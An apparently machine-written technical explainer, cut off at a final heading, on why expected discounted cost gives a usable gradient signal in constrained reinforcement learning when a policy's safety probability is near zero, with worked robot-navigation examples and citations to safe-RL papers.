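# Minimising expected cumulative cost to reach safe policies in constrained reinforcement learning

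## Constrained reinforcement learning and the two measures of safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm such as collisions or speeding. The agent has to keep the cost within a limit while earning reward. Researchers mostly use simulated robots to study the problem, with machines that work near people in mind.

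When harm must never happen, the natural measure of safety is the safety probability, which is the chance that a complete run contains no harm. Yet many algorithms start by reducing the expected cumulative cost, the average amount of harm per run, because an untrained agent may cause some harm in every run. Its safety probability is then zero however bad the runs are, but the expected cumulative cost still distinguishes an agent that averages fifty collisions per run from one that averages two.

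### A robot crossing a room

In a simple example, a small wheeled robot has to cross a room to reach a charging point, and some patches of the floor are dangerous. The *state* $s_t$ describes the robot's position, its speed and the location of the patches at step $t$. The *action* $a_t$ is what the robot does at that step, such as turning left or driving forward. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. In current work the policy is usually a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$.

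One run of the policy produces a *trajectory* $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$. The same policy can produce many trajectories, because it chooses actions at random and the room may vary (the wheels slip, or somebody has moved the patches).

At each step the environment returns a *reward* $r_t$, here the robot's progress towards the charging point, and a *cost* $c_t$, here 1 if the robot is on a dangerous patch and 0 otherwise. A designer can also make the cost a continuous function of the distance to the danger, as Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For now, we assume only that the cost is never negative, and is positive only when something unsafe happens.

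The room is only slightly simpler than the standard test. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used suite of simulated robot tasks with hazard areas that produce a cost when the robot enters them, pillars it must not touch, and vases it must not touch or displace.

The last component is the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A reward or cost at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so later steps count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a hazard at step 10 counts about 35% as much as a hazard at step 0.

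### A cost limit, or no violations at all

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It uses two averages over the trajectories of a policy, the expected discounted reward and the expected discounted cost:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

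The problem is to find

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. A policy that satisfies the constraint is *feasible*, and any other is infeasible. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem this way, with room for several costs that each have their own limit. One cost is enough here.

The hard-constrained problem keeps the objective and replaces the limit on an average with a ban. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, write it as

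$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\exists t : c_t > 0\big] = 0.$$

The two problems are equivalent when $d = 0$. Costs are never negative, so if violations had positive probability, $J_c(\pi)$ would be positive. Therefore $J_c(\pi) = 0$ if and only if violations have probability zero. Wagner and colleagues use this fact to apply existing CMDP algorithms to the hard problem by setting the limit to zero. The equivalence holds only at exactly zero, so drawing any conclusion about the probability of a violation from a small positive $J_c$ requires a separate argument.

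### Both measures on five trajectories

The *safety probability* of a policy is the probability that its trajectory contains no step with positive cost:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(\pi) = \mathbb{P}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[c_t = 0 \text{ for all } t\big].$$

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) defines the same kind of safety over a fixed number of steps, calling a policy $(1-\delta)$-safe if the state stays inside a safe set at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$. In experiments, this probability is estimated as the share of episodes with zero cost.

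Suppose the robot makes five runs of five steps each (the numbers are invented), and take $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Run | Cost at steps 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Free of violations? | Discounted cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | yes | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | no | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | no | 2.439 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | yes | 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | no | 0.656 |

Two of the five runs are clean, so the estimated safety probability is 0.4. The discounted costs add up to 3.824, so the estimate of $J_c$ is 3.824 / 5, or about 0.76.

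If only run 3 changes, so that the robot leaves the patch after one step instead of three, the estimate of $J_c$ drops to about 0.46 and the safety probability stays at 0.4. If only run 5 changes, so that the robot avoids its single late mistake, the estimate of $J_c$ falls only to about 0.63, but the safety probability rises to 0.6. The first change is therefore much better when judged by expected cost, even though only the second raises the safety probability.

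### Soft constraints, hard constraints and the number 25

A *soft constraint* allows some violations and a *hard constraint* allows none. Wagner and colleagues give battery use and wear as examples of soft constraints. A robot can use some of its battery as long as it finishes the job before the battery runs out. Collisions with people call for a hard constraint.

The case for limiting expected cost originally came from dissatisfaction with fixed penalties. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. The post proposes choosing an acceptable collision rate and letting training adjust the fine until the car meets it. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in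 Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, adds that a designer cannot check before training whether a given penalty matches the safety specification. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too large a penalty may prevent the agent from learning anything. This is a good argument for using constraints instead of penalties, but it doesn't support any particular limit and applies equally well to a limit of zero.

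They set the limit at $d = 25$. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the undiscounted total cost. A feasible policy may therefore interact unsafely in 2.5% of its steps. Ji and colleagues used the same limit to compare algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium. On the task in which a simple "point" robot drives to a series of goals, a trust-region method with an adjustable penalty on cost complied with the limit, with a cost of about 23 per episode, or 0.91 of the limit.

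Two very different policies can have an expected cumulative cost of exactly 25, and both are feasible. One drives through a hazard for 25 steps in every episode, so its safety probability is zero. The other has 39 clean episodes out of 40 and spends the whole of the fortieth on a hazard, so its safety probability is 0.975. Chen and colleagues object that a policy can satisfy a CMDP's constraint with violations in every trajectory, as the first policy does. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that an expected-cost limit does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones.

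Ray and colleagues left the threshold $d$ to the human designer and called it a hyperparameter, a setting the experimenter picks, so the benchmark's value of 25 was not a judgement about how many collisions are tolerable. Zero may also have been a poor fit for some of the tasks. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) notes that the original point-robot goal environment was not designed for zero-cost tasks, and its experiments use a different layout, with eight hazards of radius 0.3 m.

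Wagner and colleagues object to this freedom because they think a positive limit confuses defining the problem with tuning the algorithm. They reran their comparison algorithms with a limit of 15 instead of 0. On the easier tasks, the policies became significantly less safe and earned hardly any more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly, but the policies were clearly less safe. This tests only one alternative limit on one suite of simulated tasks, and it has no bearing on the battery case, where the designer wants a positive limit. For collisions, it suggests that allowing a positive limit gains little reward.

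### Policy gradients, advantages and the trust region

Training changes the weights $\theta$ in small steps. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which an expected return rises fastest, and its simplest form is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the discounted return of the trajectory. The algorithm runs the policy, multiplies each trajectory's return by the gradient of the log-probability of its actions, and averages. Actions from high-return trajectories become more likely. No model of the room is necessary, because the room's own transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out of the gradient.

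These estimates are noisy, and a *baseline* reduces the noise. Say the robot faces one choice, a short route with return 3 or a long route with return 1, and takes each with probability 0.5. Let a single weight $\theta$ control the choice through a logistic function, so that the gradient of the log-probability is $+0.5$ for the short route and $-0.5$ for the long one. A run along the short route then contributes $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ to the estimate, and a run along the long route contributes $-0.5$. The average, 0.5, is correct, but the individual samples disagree even about the sign. Subtract the mean return of 2 first, and the contributions are $1 \times 0.5$ and $(-1) \times (-0.5)$. Both are 0.5. (Noise does not usually vanish altogether like this, but subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action never changes the average.)

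The *advantage* extends the idea to every state. Achiam and colleagues define it as $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ there. In the example, the short route has an advantage of $+1$. Cost advantages are defined the same way, with $c_t$ in place of $r_t$, and an algorithm reduces cost by stepping against the gradient of $J_c$. The gradient formula also works for the safety probability if $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a clean trajectory and 0 for any other. If a batch contains no clean trajectories, however, the estimate is exactly zero.

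How far should one step go? The samples all come from the current policy $\pi_k$, so the algorithm works with a surrogate, an estimate of the new policy's return that uses the states $\pi_k$ visited and the advantages measured there. At $\pi_k$ itself the surrogate has the right value and the right gradient, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes in its summary of the method. Further away it degrades, since a different policy visits different states. Trust-region methods therefore require the new policy to stay within an average KL divergence $\delta$ of the old one, where (in one of the two directions in use)

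$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi)[s] = \sum_a \pi_k(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_k(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Moving the probability of the short route from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a divergence of about 0.02, while moving it from 0.5 to 0.9 gives about 0.51. The set of policies within $\delta$ is the *trust region*. This $\delta$ is unrelated to the one in "$(1-\delta)$-safe".

Achiam and colleagues prove that one trust-region step for reward alone cannot lower the expected return by more than $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$, so it is more useful as a reason to keep steps small than as a prediction of any one step's effect.

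### Safe after training, or safe throughout

"Safe" can describe either the trained policy or the training process. In OpenAI's example, a factory robot arm learning to assemble parts may begin by flailing at random and could hit somebody nearby long before it has a good policy. Avoiding that kind of harm is the *safe exploration* problem. Ray and colleagues therefore measure the final policy's cost separately from the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. Eckel and colleagues propose another training-time measure, based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row.

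A training run can include many unsafe steps and still satisfy the constraint on average. With the limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a run does so if its cost rate is at most 0.025. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run could satisfy the constraint with 250,000 unsafe steps.

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to respect the limit, at least approximately. The version of their update that carries the full guarantee always has a solution if the initial policy is feasible. When the limit is zero, a policy that violates safety in every trajectory is infeasible, and the guarantee does not cover training from that policy to the first feasible one. The agent also learns from its violations during this period. Ray and colleagues observe that standard methods that neither store old experience nor build a model of the environment "must continually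 experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

Reducing an unsafe policy's cost by trial and error requires an environment where violations do no harm. Wagner and colleagues state that they care about the policy as deployed, and they assume that training takes place in simulation or in a controlled environment that safely contains the violations. This assumption is ordinary, since most reinforcement learning already happens in simulators, but it makes the result depend on how faithful the simulator is. Ji and colleagues warn that findings from their suite may transfer poorly to complex real-world applications. Ray and colleagues expect that training for problems centred on people will move into the real world because faithful simulators will be hard to build.

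## Why the safety probability gives almost no signal when every trajectory is unsafe

Under its first policy, the robot may touch a dangerous patch in every run. Following the gradient of the safety probability would be the most direct way to improve the policy. A formula for this gradient exists, but estimates of it are useless until the robot completes some runs safely.

### The gradient and its estimate

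Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, published what they believe is the first explicit formula. Suppose the starting state is safe and $T$ more states follow. Let $G = 1$ if all of those states are safe, and $G = 0$ otherwise. The average of $G$ over trajectories is the safety probability, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta P_{\text{safe}}(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[G \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

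They prove this with a recursion that works through the episode one step at a time. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a shorter proof that covers other constraints too. The probability of a trajectory is the product

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \eta(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ holds the environment's transition probabilities. The safety probability is the integral of $G(\tau)\, p_\theta(\tau)$ over all trajectories. Since $G$ depends only on the trajectory, the weights $\theta$ enter only through $p_\theta$. Substituting $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$ turns the gradient into the expectation of $G\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)$. The logarithm changes the product into a sum, and only the policy terms in that sum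 depend on $\theta$.

This is the ordinary policy gradient with $G$ in place of the return. Because a return is a sum, an algorithm can drop the rewards that came before an action and multiply the action's gradient by only the later rewards. But $G$ is a product of factors that are each 0 or 1, so one unsafe step anywhere in the episode sets it to zero for every action, including the good ones.

To estimate the gradient, Chen and colleagues replace the expectation with sampled episodes. They call the result SPG-REINFORCE (SPG stands for "safe policy gradient", and REINFORCE is a classic policy-gradient algorithm). Averaged over a batch of $N$ episodes, it is

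$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} G^{(n)} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid s_t^{(n)}\big).$$

If the batch contains no safe episode, $\hat g$ is exactly zero, and an episode with one unsafe step contributes nothing, the same as an episode with fifty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe episodes produce no update and that this slows convergence, but leave the problem to later work.

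Putting more weight on safety doesn't help. The algorithm in Chen and colleagues' follow-up paper adds the reward gradient to $\lambda$ times the safety gradient, and raises $\lambda$ after each unsafe episode, by 0.0019 with their settings for a navigation task. But the safety gradient is zero until a safe episode occurs, so until then the policy trains on reward alone.

Their experiments succeeded, but probably not from a starting policy whose trajectories were all unsafe. In the navigation task, the untrained policy has a mean velocity of zero, so the agent typically drifts less than one unit from its starting point on a map ten units wide. Most of its first episodes were therefore presumably safe. In their lunar-lander task, even a policy trained without a constraint stayed under the speed limit in 84.3% of evaluation episodes. The unconstrained policies in their two Safety Gym tasks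 were safe about 80% of the time.

### The true gradient is also close to zero

A larger batch would make the estimate more accurate, but the true gradient may itself be zero. A probability cannot be negative, so a policy with a safety probability of zero is at the minimum, and the gradient there is zero if it exists.

The safety probability is rarely exactly zero with the Gaussian policies common in robotics. These policies give every action positive probability density, so if safe trajectories have positive probability under one setting of the weights, they do under every setting. The usual case is therefore a safety probability that is tiny but positive.

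The gradient is then tiny as well. $G$ equals 1 with probability $P_{\text{safe}}$, and the sum in the formula has $T$ terms. If no term is larger than $M$ in norm, then

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta P_{\text{safe}}\big\| \le T M \, P_{\text{safe}}.$$

Mestres and colleagues assume a bound of this kind in their proof. It fails for a Gaussian policy unless the designer truncates the actions, which they consider harmless in practice. With the bound and a fixed episode length, the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the safety probability.

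### One hundred steps, each safe with probability 0.9

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and at each step the policy independently takes a safe action with probability $q = 0.9$. Treat $q$ itself as the only adjustable weight. The average episode then has 10 unsafe steps, and the safety probability is

$$P_{\text{safe}} = q^{100} = 0.9^{100} \approx 0.000027,$$

or about 2.7 in 100,000. A batch of 200 episodes contains at least one safe episode with probability $1 - (1 - 0.000027)^{200}$, about 0.5%.

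This batch size is realistic, since Wagner and colleagues also collect 20,000 steps for each update on Safety-Gymnasium. If $q$ stayed at 0.9 throughout one of their 1,000-update training runs, about five batches would contain a safe episode, and the other 995 or so would give a gradient estimate of exactly zero.

The true derivative is $100\,q^{99} \approx 0.003$. Raising $q$ from 0.90 to 0.91 triples the safety probability, to about 8 in 100,000, but the difference would almost never show up in a batch of 200.

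A safe step has a log-probability gradient of $1/q$, or about 1.11. A safe episode therefore contributes about 111 to the estimate, and every other episode contributes 0. Averaged over a batch of 200, one safe episode gives an estimate of 0.56, which is nearly 190 times the true derivative. The estimator is unbiased, but no single batch can come close to the true value. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the derivative would take about 3.8 million episodes.

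| Chance $q$ that a step is safe | Safety probability | Batches of 200 with a safe episode | Derivative with respect to $q$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.0000000002 | 0.000004% | 0.00000003 |
| 0.90 | 0.000027 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.95 | 0.0059 | 70% | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | almost 100% | 37 |

The safety probability is a good training signal for a policy that is already fairly safe. At $q = 0.99$, more than a third of episodes are safe, and the derivative is more than 12,000 times as large as at $q = 0.90$.

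The example is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that steps are independent. A real robot that drives onto a dangerous patch tends to stay there for several steps, so its violations come in clusters. With the same average number of unsafe steps, clustering leaves more episodes with no violations.

Subtracting a constant baseline $b$ from $G$ makes the update non-zero, but nearly all of it is noise. Each unsafe episode then contributes $-b$ times the sum of its log-probability gradients. An unsafe step has a gradient of $-1/(1-q) = -10$. For an episode with 8 unsafe steps, the sum is about $+22$, so the episode contributes $-22b$ and pushes $q$ down. An episode with 12 unsafe steps contributes $+22b$ and pushes $q$ up. The update moves away from both episodes because both failed, even though the first was better. These contributions almost cancel on average, since the baseline leaves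 the expected gradient at 0.003.

### The same problem with sparse rewards

Tasks with sparse rewards, where the agent earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal, have the same difficulty. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses a chain of $H + 2$ states with a reward at the far end. For some poor policies, the gradient is exponentially small in $H$, and so are the higher derivatives up to an order of about $H / \log H$. An algorithm that stops when the gradient is small would stop at such a policy. Gradient estimates from samples are almost always zero, because random exploration has an exponentially small chance of reaching the goal.

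*MADE* (2021), a paper on exploration, includes experiments on the same chain. The agent earns the reward only if it takes the right action at every step, so the reward has the same all-or-nothing structure as $G$. According to the paper, plain policy gradients need exponentially many updates on this problem even when the gradients are exact. The 100-step example behaves similarly. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.01, reaching near-perfect safety takes roughly 300 updates from $q = 0.9$ and about 32 million from $q = 0.8$.

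*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) models sparse-reward training as a random walk. Much of the loss surface is flat, so the updates lose their drift and only noise moves the weights. Training with the safety term in SPG-REINFORCE gets stuck slightly differently, because the term's estimate is exactly zero in a batch without safe episodes and so doesn't add even noise.

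A more important difference is in the available remedies. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) also proves that the true gradient vanishes in its sparse-reward setting. Its remedy is to train exploratory policies on intrinsic rewards, which the designer adds to guide exploration. The designer of a safety task often doesn't need to invent a denser signal, because the environment already returns a cost at each step. In the 100-step example, the expected number of unsafe steps falls at the same rate whatever the value of $q$, but multiplying the steps together into $G$ discards that information.

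### Crediting the safe part of an episode

An episode that goes wrong at step 60 still contains 59 safe steps. Chen and colleagues use this in a second estimator, SPG-Actor-Critic. They split $G$ at step $t$ into two factors. The first, $G^c_t$, equals 1 if the episode has been safe up to and including step $t$. The second, $G_{t+1}$, equals 1 if it stays safe from step $t+1$ to the end. They then replace the second factor with its expected value given the current state and action:

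$$\hat g_{\text{AC}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G^c_t \;\mathbb{E}\big[G_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t\big]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The expected value is the probability of remaining safe for the rest of the episode, which a learned model called a critic has to estimate. With a good critic, the actions before the first violation receive some credit even though the episode is unsafe.

In the 100-step example, a perfect critic would cut the standard deviation of the gradient estimate by a factor of about seven. An episode with nine safe steps before its first violation, which is the average, would contribute about 0.0005 instead of 0. The expected gradient would still be 0.003, because the critic does not change the estimator's mean.

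Chen and colleagues support the lower variance with a theorem that $X = \sum_t G$ has a larger variance than $Y = \sum_t G^c_t\, \mathbb{E}[G_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t]$. They call the same claim about the gradient estimates "merely an intuition", because neither sum includes the term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. They also state a strict inequality but prove only that the variance of $X$ is at least as large as that of $Y$. The variances are equal when no trajectory is safe, because $X$ and $Y$ are then always zero. In five runs of the navigation task, SPG-Actor-Critic did converge faster than SPG-REINFORCE and with less variation in safety.

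The critic also has to learn from the same episodes. Chen and colleagues set its target at step $t$ to 1 if all later steps in the episode were safe, and to 0 otherwise. If every episode in a batch has a violation, the target is 0 at every step before an episode's last violation. Targets of 1 occur only after it, when $G^c_t$ is 0 and the critic's value has no effect. A critic that fits these data accurately therefore outputs a value near zero at the steps where the estimator uses it.

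Some critics could still give a non-zero signal. The critic in the navigation task takes the distance to the nearest obstacle as its only input, so it can't distinguish early steps from late ones. It would average the late steps, when the rest of the episode is likely to be safe, with the early steps, when a violation is almost certain. It would therefore overestimate the chance of staying safe early on, and its signal would be biased. A critic trained by temporal differences, which learns the value of each step from the estimated value of the next, could in principle multiply short-run probabilities together and arrive at 0.00003 without any safe episodes in its training data. But it would need to be very accurate, since a 1% error in each of 100 factors can change the product by a factor of about 2.7.

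Evidence from robotics also suggests that an actor-critic scheme isn't enough. Mestres and colleagues trained control policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, estimating the constraint gradients with a learned critic. They found that using the safety probability as the constraint "tends to stall learning, possibly due to its sparse nature", and switched to a cumulative cost. They give no figures for the stalled runs, but sparsity is a plausible explanation for the humanoid, whose walking task has 500 control steps per episode. If the steps were independent, each would have to be safe with probability 0.9986 for half of the episodes to be safe.

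### Smoothing the line between safe and unsafe

Another remedy is to replace the yes-or-no factors with gradual ones. Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe safety with a function $h$ of the state that is negative when the state is safe. With $x = -h$, a positive $x$ is a margin of safety and a negative $x$ is the depth of a violation. They replace each indicator with

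$$\phi(x, \tau) = \frac{1 + a_1 \tau}{1 + a_2 \tau\, e^{-x/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ (here a smoothing width, not a trajectory) lies between 0 and 1, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are constants with $0 < a_2 < a_1/(1 + a_1)$. They multiply the factors over all steps and average over trajectories. Under mild assumptions, the gradient of this average converges to the gradient of the safety probability as $\tau$ approaches zero.

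The approximation helps because a shallow violation now scores better than a deep one. With $a_1 = 0.1$, $a_2 = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the factor for a step with a violation of depth 0.5 is 0.58. An episode with ten such steps and ninety clearly safe ones scores about 0.01, and the score rises as the violations become shallower, which gives the optimiser a gradient to follow. But a policy that always produces such episodes has a safety probability of zero, so the approximation is poor. With $\tau = 0.01$ the approximation is much better, but the factor drops to about $4 \times 10^{-19}$ and the surface is flat again. Peng and colleagues recommend a small fixed $\tau$, which favours accuracy over a usable gradient.

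They also rescale the safety gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. This helps when the estimated safety gradient is accurate but very short. It cannot help when the estimate is exactly zero, because there is nothing to rescale, and it gives a noisy estimate as much influence as an accurate one.

The method needs considerably more information than SPG-REINFORCE. The constraint function $h$ has to be differentiable, which rules out an environment that returns only a cost of 0 or 1. The algorithm also needs a differentiable model of the dynamics, because it computes the gradient by backpropagating through simulated trajectories. Peng and colleagues used 4,096 trajectories of 40 steps for each update. They tested the method on a car-following task, in which one car has to keep a gap of more than 2 (presumably metres) behind another. The task has three state variables and linear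 equations of motion, so they could write the model down exactly. The robot crossing the room has no such model, and if its only safety signal is whether it is on a patch, the method has no degree of violation to smooth.

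## How the expected discounted cost gives a signal

Even when the robot touches a dangerous patch in every run, it spends longer on patches in some runs than in others, and the gradient of $J_c$ uses these differences.

### The cost gradient

Take the general policy-gradient formula, put the discounted cost in place of the return, and drop the costs that came before each action, as with rewards. This leaves

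$$\nabla_\theta J_c(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t W_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big], \qquad W_t = \sum_{u \ge t} \gamma^u c_u .$$

The weight $W_t$ is the discounted cost from step $t$ onwards. Run 3 in the five-run example had costs 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its five actions have weights 2.439, 2.439, 1.539, 0.729 and 0. The action at step 0 took the robot onto the patch, and its weight is the full discounted cost of the run. The action at step 3 got the robot off the patch but still has a weight of 0.729, because the robot was on the patch when it acted. Subtracting the cost expected from that state as a baseline corrects for this.

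To reduce cost, the algorithm steps against the gradient, so a larger weight makes an action less likely. Suppose one episode has 12 violations and another has 40, ignoring discounting and timing. With a baseline of 26, the average of the two, the actions in the first episode get a weight of $-14$ and those in the second $+14$. The update makes the first episode's behaviour more likely and the second's less likely. Because both episodes are unsafe, the sampled gradient of the safety probability would be zero for both.

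### Ten violations in a hundred steps

In the 100-step example, each step is safe with probability $q$, so the expected number of violations is $100(1-q)$. At $q = 0.9$ this is 10, and it falls by 100 per unit of $q$, whereas the safety probability has a derivative of only 0.003 at the same point. Raising $q$ from 0.90 to 0.91 removes one violation per episode on average. The count has a standard deviation of 3 across episodes, so its mean over a batch of 200 episodes has a standard error of about 0.2, which makes the improvement easy to see.

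Discounting changes the scale but not the pattern. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a formula for converting a violation rate $\rho$ over $N$ steps into a discounted cost, assuming that violations are spread evenly:

$$J_c = \rho\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, $N = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the result is about 6.3, and the derivative with respect to $q$ is about $-63$. (For long episodes the paper drops $\gamma^N$, which would give 10. That is too rough here, because $0.99^{100}$ is still 0.37.)

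The gradient estimate is also far less noisy, relative to its size, than the estimate for the safety probability. Without discounting or a baseline, a single episode's estimate has a standard deviation of about 230 around the true value of $-100$. Averaging over a batch of 200 episodes reduces the standard error to 16. Reducing it to a tenth of the derivative takes about 520 episodes, compared with 3.8 million for the safety probability.

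### A cost built from a safety rule

In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) use the sum of costs for training and check whether each episode is free of violations. Their method, PSyCo, takes a logical formula $\phi$ and requires that, with at least a given probability, it holds in every state of an episode. A step costs zero if it leads to a state where $\phi$ holds and a positive amount otherwise. A starting state that violates $\phi$ adds 1. If every violation costs 1, the total is the number of violations, which Belzner and Wirsing say gives "a more fine-grained learning signal" than a binary reward for satisfying the formula throughout the episode.

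The finer signal keeps the same definition of safety, since the total cost is zero exactly when no state in the episode violates $\phi$. To verify a trained policy, PSyCo runs more episodes and checks whether each total is zero. It treats the results like coin tosses and uses them to update a probability distribution over the policy's true chance of completing an episode safely. Verification stops once this distribution makes it probable enough that the policy meets the requirement or that it fails.

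### Cost critics

A cost critic predicts $V_c(s)$, the discounted future cost from state $s$, and an algorithm can use its predictions to estimate cost advantages. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an action with a positive cost advantage is more costly than expected in that state, so training should make it less likely, the opposite of what it should do for a positive reward advantage.

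A common way to train the critic is to move $V_c(s_t)$ towards $c_t + \gamma V_c(s_{t+1})$. Suppose the robot drives straight at a narrow patch, spends one step on it, and then continues over clean floor. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let all predictions start at zero. After one pass through the data, the critic predicts a cost of 1 on the patch. It predicts 0.9 one step before the patch after the second pass, 0.81 two steps before after the third, and 0.729 three steps before after the fourth. Nothing unsafe has happened three steps before the patch, but turning towards clean floor there now has an advantage of $-0.729$. The algorithm can therefore favour the turn without waiting for the episode to end.

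In the 100-step example, a perfect critic would give every unsafe action an advantage of 0.9 and every safe action $-0.1$. The number of episodes needed for a standard error of a tenth would drop from about 520 to about 7.

Learned critics tend to underestimate cost, which is dangerous. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared critics' predictions with average costs over 1,000 episodes for two methods, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and one that adjusts its penalty on cost with a feedback controller. The critics consistently predicted too little cost in both.

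They attribute this to the algorithm picking the action with the lowest predicted cost, because the lowest of several noisy predictions is usually too low. If two actions both have a true cost of 5, and each prediction is off by $+1$ or $-1$ at random, the smaller prediction averages 4.5. A policy trained on such predictions comes to favour states that only look safe. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure, which makes the agent more cautious.

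An algorithm can also use the sampled costs directly, without a critic. Wagner and colleagues compared their method with and without one. With the same settings, the version without a critic was safer but earned less reward. After they adjusted one setting, the two versions made similar trade-offs between safety and reward. Leaving out the critic cut computation by more than a factor of ten, and their main results use the version without it.

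### What discounting contributes

The advantage of expected cost so far comes from counting violations. Many environments end the episode at the first violation, however, and then there is nothing to count. With a cost of 1 and $\gamma = 1$, every unsafe episode costs 1 and every safe episode costs 0, so

$$J_c(\pi) = 1 - P_{\text{safe}}(\pi).$$

Minimising the expected cost is now the same problem as maximising the safety probability. At $q = 0.9$ the derivative is $-0.003$, and the signal is no better.

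A discount factor below 1 restores some of it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 10 costs 0.90 and one at step 99, the last step, costs 0.37. Episodes that fail late are now better than episodes that fail early. In the 100-step example with early termination,

$$J_c = (1-q)\,\frac{1-(\gamma q)^{100}}{1-\gamma q},$$

which is about 0.92 at $q = 0.9$, with a derivative of about $-0.84$. This is nearly 300 times as large as without discounting, and with a constant baseline roughly 600 episodes are enough to estimate it to within a tenth.

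We can explain the improvement by treating the discount factor $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step rather than stopping. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) shows that a discounted safety value is exactly the probability of staying safe until this random stop. The policy with $q = 0.9$ completes 100 steps safely about 3 times in 100,000, but it stays safe until the random stop about 8% of the time because some of these episodes are very short. Discounting therefore replaces the original task with an easier one, which the policy sometimes completes safely.

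The drawback is that delaying a violation counts as an improvement. A robot that circles for 90 steps before driving onto a patch has a lower discounted cost than one that drives onto it immediately, although both have a safety probability of zero.

### First-hit reachability

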